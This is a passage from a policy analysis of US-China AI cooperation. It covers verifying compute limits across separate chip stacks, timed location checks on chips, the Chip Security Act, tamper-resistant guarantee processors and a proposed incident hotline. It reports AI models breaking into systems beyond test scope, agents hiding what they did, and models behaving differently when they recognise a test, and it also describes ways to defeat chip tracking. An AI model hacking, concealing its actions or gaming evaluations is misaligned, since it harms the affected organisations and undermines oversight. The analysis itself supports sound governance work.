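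Separate hardware stacks change which side has to trust the other. When a Chinese developer uses Nvidia chips, American inspectors can have some confidence in the record, but the developer worries about hidden functions. Huawei chips remove that worry, but American inspectors then have to rely on a Chinese company to report honestly on Chinese developers. Huawei could disclose its designs and let inspectors scan a sample of chips to check that they match, but engineers have not yet shown that this works for something as complex as an AI processor.

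Even a friendly supplier's security features are often weak. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion. Monitoring through chip security features depends on a trusted supplier more than any other method does, and it would probably not work across separate hardware stacks unless Huawei revealed far more than chip companies normally do.

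### Satellites, electricity and human sources

Satellites can detect a data centre's heat and cooling equipment without anyone's permission, regardless of who made its chips. Separation may even make large sites easier to find, because Chinese chips use more electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's system of 384 linked processors draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. If a Chinese data centre needed twice the power for the same work, a 10²⁶-operation training run over 100 days would draw 58 megawatts (MW) instead of 29, well above the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

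The same inefficiency makes it harder to estimate a site's computing power. A building that draws 58 MW could hold 58,000 H100s or Huawei chips with the computing power of 29,000 H100s, and an analyst would have to know which before estimating the largest training run it could support. Electricity records could help show when the chips are busy, but they belong to Chinese power companies. Analysts also can't use them to tell an AI cluster from a smelter or any other plant that runs day and night.

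A government trying to hide a site has a better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run falls within that range.

Whistleblowers and spies matter more as other sources disappear. An engineer can report a secret project whatever hardware it uses, and a Chinese company that designs, makes and operates its own chips needs many employees who know something about its work. But full separation would send home the foreign technicians who service chipmaking machines in Chinese factories and may notice how heavily the machines are used.

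### Different chips, different units

Monitoring a treaty would require a common unit of computing power, and H100-equivalents are a poor unit for comparing chips with different strengths. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with only 15% of an H100's calculation speed but high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100s, even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model, according to ChinaTalk.

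The unit used to measure chips can change how the two countries compare. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in calculating speed but 3.2% in memory bandwidth. If an agreement limited each country's stock of chips, Chinese negotiators would prefer to measure it by calculating speed, because that makes their chips count for less, and American negotiators would prefer memory bandwidth.

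A chip's specifications can also differ from its performance. By its specifications, the Ascend 910C is worth 0.77 of an H100, but researchers at DeepSeek put it at 0.6, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China has about 650,000 of these chips, which amount to 499,000 H100-equivalents by the first figure and 390,000 by the second, a difference of nearly four 10²⁶-FLOP training runs. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* warns for similar reasons that a single total gives only partial information.

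### Re-running a sample of the work

Separate stacks make it harder to check a declared training run by repeating part of it on trusted computers, because computers round off numbers and the order of the steps affects the rounding. Suppose a chip that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Nvidia and Huawei chips split up the same calculation differently, and training repeats such sums trillions of times.

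Inspectors would have to accept results that only roughly match. The more difference they allow, the more room a developer has to declare something slightly different from what it did. Some calculations do not transfer directly. The 910C, for example, lacks built-in support for the 8-bit numbers that newer chips use to save time.

Moving a large job from one stack to the other is difficult even when everyone wants it to work. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

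The obvious remedy is to check Huawei jobs on Huawei chips and Nvidia jobs on Nvidia chips. In the design Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting country supplies and guards the trusted computers, while the inspected country controls what information leaves the building. American inspectors would therefore need Huawei chips, and would need to be confident that nobody had altered them to confirm false results. They might pick the chips at random from working data centres, since China could not easily tamper with the chosen chips without tampering with all of them. This method can work with separate hardware stacks, but it requires a second set of trusted computers and much more engineering.

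### Sensors outside the chip

Power meters and network taps suit separate stacks better than built-in features, because inspectors could attach them to existing data centres no matter who made the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries could use the same simple, published design, watch each other make the devices, and take random samples apart.

To tell from the readings whether a data centre is doing undeclared work, inspectors still need to know how fast the declared work should run on its chips and how much power it should use. For Nvidia systems, they could learn this from many customers. Huawei is about to ship systems that connect 8,192 chips through several layers of network, where speed depends on which chips are exchanging data. It does not publish the figures outsiders would need to predict how these systems perform. Inspectors could measure performance themselves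 if China gave them test time on the machines.

### Inspections and what they reveal

Inspectors can count Huawei chips as easily as Nvidia ones, and cutting the power stops either kind from training AI models. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this. It would have inspectors continuously check how declared data centres use their chips, and would require owners to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not adequately verify. But the country whose chips were harder to verify would lose more of its computing power.

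It is hard to get governments to let inspectors in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promises, but the same information may help a rival attack or weaken it. If no level of inspection satisfies both needs, the two countries keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

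Suppose an agreement would benefit China by 5 units before subtracting the harm from inspections. Full access to chip factories would catch a large violation 80% of the time, but would harm China by 6 units because Washington could use what it learned. Visits to data centres alone would harm China by 2 units and catch a violation 40% of the time. If the United States insists on at least a 60% chance of detection, neither option is acceptable to both countries.

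Export controls make openness riskier for China. An inspector who asked where Huawei gets its HBM might expose a smuggling route, and one who toured SMIC would learn which imported machines it most needed. American officials could then target these with new restrictions. If Washington credibly promised not to do so, and the harm to China from full access fell from 6 to 3, China could accept it. The United States would face a milder version of the same problem, since Chinese inspectors might learn technical secrets from American data centres.

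Technology can ease the trade-off by limiting what inspectors learn. A trusted computer could examine a model's training records and release only a "pass" or "fail" result. This protects software better than factories, because an inspector cannot count production lines without seeing them. Governments have also accepted some exposure in the past, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although the information would have helped an attacker.

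### How separation could help

With separate stacks, neither country has to run its most important AI on hardware that its rival might be able to track or disable. Chinese officials have treated Nvidia's chips with suspicion for that reason. A treaty that depended on Nvidia and TSMC would give Washington control over China's supply of chips and most of the evidence about who was complying. Two separate industries would make the governments more equal, since each could open its own factories to inspectors and bar them again if the other cheated.

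The Soviet Union built its missiles without American parts, and the two countries still verified limits on them. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna in Utah. AI chips would be harder to monitor this way. A missile leaves a factory in a container the size of a railway wagon, and finding a single banned one would have proved a violation, whereas chips leave by the thousand in ordinary boxes, nearly all of them for legitimate customers.

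The advantage of separation also depends on China opening its factories to inspection, which it has not offered to do. Without that, the United States would lose the records it can use today without replacing them. If both governments agreed to inspections, they could use the same equipment to check their AI chips even if the chips themselves were different. Power meters and network taps are far simpler than AI processors, and both countries could build them to one design.

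## Chip tracking as export enforcement and as treaty verification

Location verification is closer to wide use than most tools in the treaty proposals. Nvidia already has software for it, and Congress may soon require exporters to use it or something similar. The aim in both cases is to keep chips out of China, so Chinese officials know the technology mainly as part of an embargo. That could make them reluctant to accept it in a safety agreement.

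### How a delay limits distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track AI chips because GPS signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and smugglers can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Researchers prefer to time a message, an idea that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, developed for AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The check works like this:

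1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal covers at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. For example, a server in Kuala Lumpur could check a chip that is supposed to be in the same city. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China.

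The check can confirm that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also delays replies. A 30-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network.

Using several servers gives a better estimate, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to rented processors, with public measurement servers as landmarks. One of the 169 servers that responded gave a physically impossible result because its operator had registered the wrong location, so the landmarks' locations need checking too.

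Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a signal round trip of a third of a millisecond and is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

The result is reliable only if the key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could load it onto a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would then answer the server in the chip's place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying chips by characteristics of their hardware instead, and their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests.

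Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe other ways to cheat. An adversary could take over a landmark server, or use a fast private cable to make a distant chip seem closer than it would over the ordinary internet. The method also cannot follow a chip during shipping or storage, because the chip has to be running and online to reply.

Location verification cannot show who is using a chip or what it is computing. A chip in Malaysia passes the check whether it serves a local hospital or trains a Chinese company's next model. This is a serious gap for export enforcement, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers get more than twice as much computing power from chips rented abroad as from smuggled ones.

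### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

US authorities have already secretly tracked some shipments. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that they put tracking devices in the packaging of selected Dell and Super Micro servers, and sometimes inside the servers themselves.

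In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the men allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working copies of servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

A dummy server cannot sign a message, so a location check would have made that trick harder. The owner could still claim that the real machines were broken or switched off, and someone would have to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest telling owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours.

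Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act about a week after the indictment. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four options: timed location checks, on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and any other method the department approves. The department could therefore enforce the act without requiring location checks.

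In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which might give a smuggler time to move chips before a visit. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks the one-year deadline is too slow.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

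On 4 December, the act was one of the three chip measures still waiting for Congress to pass the defence bill. Nvidia had already announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It covers more than 100,000 processors, equal to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

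Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. Voltgrid News adds that the signed reports the software relies on work only on the Blackwell line and its successor, Vera Rubin. The system would therefore not cover the hundreds of thousands of H200s stored in Hong Kong, although engineers have built a rudimentary location check for the older H100.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. They think the method could be ready in about a year, while in 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that location checks would help investigators find leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' weaknesses.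 It recommends following up suspicious results with physical inspections.

### China's response

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

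Nvidia denied the allegation. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware". But within two weeks of the summons, White House adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for location tracking, according to *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* in Tom's Hardware. News of the hidden trackers in server shipments followed. Neither report showed that the H20 had a backdoor, but both gave Chinese buyers more reason to worry about future chips.

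In August 2025 Chinese officials went on to urge companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

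These steps also helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which Beijing wanted to support anyway. The backdoor allegation may have been a sincere concern, a useful argument for replacing Nvidia, or both. Beijing later admitted some H200s, which suggests that officials accept the risk when Chinese companies need the chips badly enough.

American assurances are weaker than they sound. The Center for AI Safety says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text it quotes says only that the act may not "be construed as requiring" them. That wording would stop the Commerce Department from using the act to demand a kill switch, but not stop Nvidia from adding one or Congress from requiring one later. Nvidia also introduced its own software as optional in 2025 but now plans to make it compulsory for some customers.

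### Enforcing a ban and verifying an agreement

A timed reply cannot switch off a chip or reveal the data it is processing. But the chip needs software to answer the server, and the manufacturer can update that software. A Chinese buyer who trusts the current version has no guarantee that an update won't add those capabilities, especially if the US government can give the manufacturer orders.

A treaty could use the same signed reply under very different conditions.

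| | Export enforcement | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | American chips sent abroad | Advanced chips in both countries, including Huawei's |
| Main question | Is the chip outside China? | Is the chip in the building its owner declared? |
| Who runs the servers | Nvidia, or a body the US government certifies | Both governments, or a third party they both accept |
| After a failed check | US investigation, possible loss of supplies | Inspection under jointly agreed rules |

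Current American policy applies the check only to exported chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three chip measures, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal. Under a treaty, the United States would also have to tag chips that stay in the country, and American data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that enforcement can prepare the way for agreements. The fight against smuggling is a reason to pay for the technology now and lets engineers test it, even if a treaty is years away. Smugglers would try to defeat the system, which would test it harder than a laboratory demonstration. If they succeeded, negotiators would know not to rely on location checks against a government.

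Success against smugglers would prove less about whether tracking could verify a treaty, because a government has more money, can order its network companies to cooperate, and can spend months extracting a key. A treaty would also need greater accuracy. An error of 32 km hardly matters when the question is whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but an area that size around Beijing or in northern Virginia can contain many data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a server very close to the chip could measure the chip's position much more precisely. To use this method, each country would have to let the other, or a neutral body, put servers beside its data centres.

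Like other checks on registered chips, location checks would miss a hidden cluster. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

Using the technology for enforcement first also has a political drawback. If every American chip carries a tracker designed to enforce an embargo, Chinese companies have another reason to buy from Huawei, and fewer Chinese data centres will contain chips that can respond to the servers. The technology would then remain useful for treaty verification only if Huawei adopted a compatible system. Washington could reduce the damage by publishing the design and having an independent body run the servers. CSET already recommends a trusted third party to avoid conflicts of interest, but one certified by the US government would reassure Beijing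 less than one that both governments had chosen.

### Hardware that both sides could trust

Some researchers have tried to design chips that neither country could secretly use against the other. Three papers commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, describe the best-developed proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a second processor alongside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. This "guarantee processor" can report what the AI chip has done and limit what it does next.

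A flexHEG could verify its location without revealing it. It would contact a landmark server, possibly anonymously, and measure the delay itself. It would then report only that it was "in an allowable area". China could show that its chips were in permitted places without giving the United States a map of its data centres.

If two governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same guarantee processor could count a run's operations and stop it at the limit. This is close to the remote switch that Chinese officials fear, so it matters who can change the rules. As a safeguard, the device could accept a new rule only if both governments had signed it with their own keys. Neither government could then lower the limit for the other's chips or add a shutdown command on its own.

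Two signatures would be worthless if the manufacturer had hidden a backdoor in the device. The devices would need published designs and joint inspections, as Baker and colleagues suggest for power meters and network taps. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat international trust in the devices as a precondition for using the technology in a treaty. Checking a small guarantee processor should be easier than checking an entire AI chip, but inspectors would also have to confirm that the AI chip could not bypass the processor.

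FlexHEGs are much less mature than location checks. The 2025 papers offer designs and a choice of components, including some that engineers might add to existing systems. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the H100's protection against reinstalling old, vulnerable software was secure enough, and thought fixing it might require new chips. They expected that adding location checks to a finished flexHEG would take less than a year. But they pointed out that a strong flexHEG would make the checks unnecessary, because a chip that reliably followed the agreed rules would do so wherever it was.

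## Agreements possible while the two technology sectors separate

Chips that both governments could trust to enforce a treaty are still being designed, but many safety agreements would work without them. For example, a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches doesn't depend on whose processors each country uses. A limit on AI training would depend much more on hardware, because each government would want to count the other's chips. The table lists agreements from those that need the least trust and checking to those that need the most.

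| Agreement | What each country relies on | What decoupling makes harder | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel declarations | The other's own interest in keeping its promise | Almost nothing | The promise itself |
| Incident warnings | The other's willingness to report and reply | Getting records from foreign data centres | Sending and receiving messages |
| Exchange of test methods | Honest descriptions of how the tests work | Sharing unpublished software with listed institutions | Published methods and general discussion |
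| Joint work against misuse by non-state actors | The other's discretion with sensitive information | Using the other's best models for defence | The shared interest in stopping attacks |
| Common release standards | The other's test results | Rewarding compliance with access to customers | Each regulator's power at home |
| Limits on training or capability | Compliance that inspectors can confirm | Counting chips and checking what they compute | Satellite images and tests of finished models |

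The order is approximate, because joint work against criminals requires more trust than comparing test methods, but the two governments already have some practice at it. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and telecoms fraud had produced results and could go further, Xinhua reported. China suspended much of this cooperation over Taiwan in 2022, and work on AI misuse would be exposed to the same risk. Chip controls threaten it less. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out before the Beijing summit, people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether the model comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen. The two governments could, for instance, both require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, which does not involve AI chips.

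Exchanges of test methods may soon face legal limits on both sides. The Entity List already restricts what Americans can send to some Chinese laboratories. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say the rules would prevent AI from escaping control or spreading improperly while still allowing normal international exchanges. A Chinese laboratory might still hesitate to share a test for dangerous hacking skills until it knew how officials would apply the rules.

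Common release standards depend more on shared markets than on trade in chips. A Chinese developer that wants American customers has a commercial reason to pass American tests, but it loses that reason if the two markets separate. Only its own government could then make it meet the standard. Beijing already requires developers to register and test public AI services. The Trump administration reviews frontier models before release under a scheme that *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) calls only "nominally" voluntary. Each government could therefore apply a similar standard at home, although neither would have to accept the other's test results.

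### How the incident channel might work

The two governments have published almost nothing about the channel beyond its existence. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council described it in the same words as the White House, except for "AI" in place of "SI". In his November speech, Bessent said that either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America. Neither government has publicly defined a serious incident, named the people who will send and receive warnings, or explained how they will prove that a message is genuine. They also have not said what a warning may contain or what the recipient should do next.

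Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have made the most detailed suggestions. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

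Elmgren and Koh's definition sets a high threshold for urgent warnings. EconoTimes reported that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. According to the German Marshall Fund, Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in July, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Probably none of these events would have met the threshold. Washington's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026), and officials could read that to include an intrusion into any government system.

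A low threshold would produce so many warnings that staff might stop taking them seriously, but a high one would leave the channel unused until a disaster. Elmgren and Koh therefore propose three levels of use, drawing on the distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Officials could discuss a case like the Australian one at a routine meeting and keep urgent messages for attacks on hospitals or power grids.

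Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department for the American end, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has testing agreements with the major American developers and could ask them what had happened. China's foreign ministry could work with the country's internet regulator, which oversees safety assessments. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military channels are more exposed to political disputes. The existing Defense Telephone Link is also slow, since the two militaries need 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

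Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue but could not personally staff a desk overnight. The Asia Society attributes the collapse of the Geneva channel mainly to its reliance on generalist diplomats and security officials, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

Authentication matters more for AI incidents than it did for older hotlines, because a model can imitate an official's voice or write a convincing false alarm. The governments could exchange digital keys in person and use them to sign every message, though a signature proves only who sent a message, not that its contents are true. They would also need a connection separate from the networks an AI agent might have entered. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency messages, which would show that the equipment worked and let the staff get to know each other.

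A useful warning might give the time of the incident, the systems affected, the agent's known methods and a way to stop it. Elmgren and Koh would exclude intelligence and any discussion of blame. Even technical facts can be sensitive, because describing the flaw an agent exploited would help the recipient exploit it too. At a Brookings event in October, the institution's China specialist Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited details and cases that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

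The governments also need a procedure for what to do after the warning. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents. It would include technical officials and company representatives. The proposal is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. Those meetings show that a narrow dialogue can last for decades, but China cancelled them, along with other talks, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

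### An attack that might be an accident

Suppose an AI agent breaks into an American water company's control system and starts changing pump settings. Technicians identify it as a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone could be running. Investigators then trace the traffic to a data centre in China. This makes a Chinese developer or the Chinese state more likely to be responsible, although a criminal could have taken over machines there.

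The company can disconnect its pumps without knowing whether the attack was deliberate, but the US government needs to know before it retaliates. The agent's behaviour may not show whether the attack was deliberate, even if the agent deletes records of its activity as a spy's tool would. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during a test reportedly also tried to hide what they had done.

The obvious step is to ask Beijing, but Bessent described a channel for warnings about a country's own models, and it is unclear whether a victim could use it to ask a question. Elmgren and Koh would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" through other mechanisms, but on Sunday night nobody can tell whether the attack is one. The channel would be most useful here if the governments agreed to treat every unexplained attack as a possible accident until they had evidence otherwise.

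Some invented numbers show how much a warning could tell Washington. Suppose American officials initially consider an accident and a deliberate Chinese attack equally likely. They expect Beijing to send a prompt warning after 60% of accidents, and after 20% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was an accident is:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

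If no warning arrives, the chance falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or 33%. A channel can therefore make silence look like a sign of guilt, even when the developer has not noticed that its agent has escaped. The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that a duty officer will acknowledge every question within an hour, even if the officer can say only that an investigation has begun.

A warning is more convincing if it contains something an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the passwords the agent has stolen or a method of shutting it down. If Beijing would provide this after 50% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, receiving it would raise Washington's estimate of the probability that the incident was an accident from 50% to 91%. Chinese officials might still hesitate, because a list of stolen passwords would show how far the agent had got, and Washington might sanction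 the developer.

Decoupling makes this case harder to resolve. American investigators could request records from a data centre in Malaysia but not from one in China, so Washington would depend more on Beijing's message and have fewer ways to check it.

### Kimmel's poll and the overlap in official documents

Kimmel polled seven former American officials and six people from AI safety or unofficial dialogues, in one of the few attempts to estimate which topics governments could negotiate successfully. The participants scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

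Both groups considered most of the topics valuable, but the safety and unofficial-dialogue group was more optimistic about what talks could achieve on nearly every one. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and repairs to open-source software a better than even chance. Weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models and non-state actors joined nuclear risk at the top of the combined ranking because, according to Kimmel, experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests in them generally align.

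Kimmel's sample, drawn from contacts and referrals, was so small that if one former official had scored a topic two points higher, that group's average would have risen by nearly 0.3. The sample also included no Chinese officials. The former officials may be better judges because they have seen talks fail, or they may underestimate how much recent AI incidents have changed both governments' interests.

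In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in documents instead. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and corporate texts, including regulations, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each text line by line in its original language and labelled passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed. Two authors then independently graded the overlap between the American and Chinese positions on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements through discussion.

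They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Documents from both countries included concerns about reliability and about how much users can learn about an AI system. For example, under both an American risk management framework and a Chinese safety standard, developers should disclose information about their models.

These findings are more hopeful than the views of the former officials in Kimmel's poll, but the two studies measured different things. Two governments can both want reliable AI without needing anything from each other, so similar documents are better evidence that parallel action is possible than that negotiations would succeed. The documents are also old, and Siddiqui and colleagues relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump later revoked. They used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and they excluded international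 declarations to capture what each country says at home. The poll does not independently confirm their results, because Kimmel took some of its topics from their work.

Neither study shows which topics Beijing would propose. According to CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, China has not publicly set out clear aims for the dialogue and has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Chinese officials may therefore be less interested in Kimmel's leading topics than the scores suggest.

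### Parallel action, Plan A and OpenAI's limits

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would require less than any negotiated limit. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because it considered this essential to its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and scientists would meet to share warnings about new dangers and ways of testing for them. Sheehan's examples at the Brookings event were models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and ways to build test environments that can contain a model.

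Sheehan argues that this approach does not require trust. Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, because a technical conversation would soon show whether those officials had thought hard about it. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is neglecting safety to win the race. Sheehan also opposes trading chips for safety measures, since he thinks a government that adopts safeguards only as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only looser export controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

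Parallel action does not bind either government, so it is insufficient where one country's safety depends on the other's restraint. Even if both governments would prefer to delay a powerful model, each might be unwilling to do so without a commitment from the other.

Plan A is meant to provide such a commitment. Kimmel describes it as a proposed deal with China under which both countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He doubts that Beijing would agree, because it may see the deal as covert containment and is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. Decoupling also makes a pause harder in practice, because inspectors would have to find and monitor chips on two separate hardware stacks within about three years.

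On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives those words a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Because better models score lower, the limit would be a minimum score.

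As the two countries' hardware diverges, a capability limit has an advantage over a training cap, because an inspector can test a finished model without knowing which chips produced it. But the inspector would need access to every powerful model, including secret ones, and a developer could submit a weaker version. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, for example, predicted text about equally well but differed in ability. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its score.

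Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to companies, so it would restrain Chinese developers only if they joined or Beijing required them to. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control is not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations, and he preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines, according to China Daily.

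### Whether modest steps lead to limits

The best argument for starting with modest cooperation is that it produces what a binding limit would need. Governments must agree how to test for a dangerous capability before they can ban it, and they need people who know how to investigate together before they can judge an alleged violation. The treaties that protect the ozone layer developed this way. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries promised to cooperate on research and share information without accepting specific cuts. Two years later, many of them agreed to binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. Ozone was an easier problem, though, because manufacturers could develop substitutes and the chemicals gave no country a decisive military advantage.

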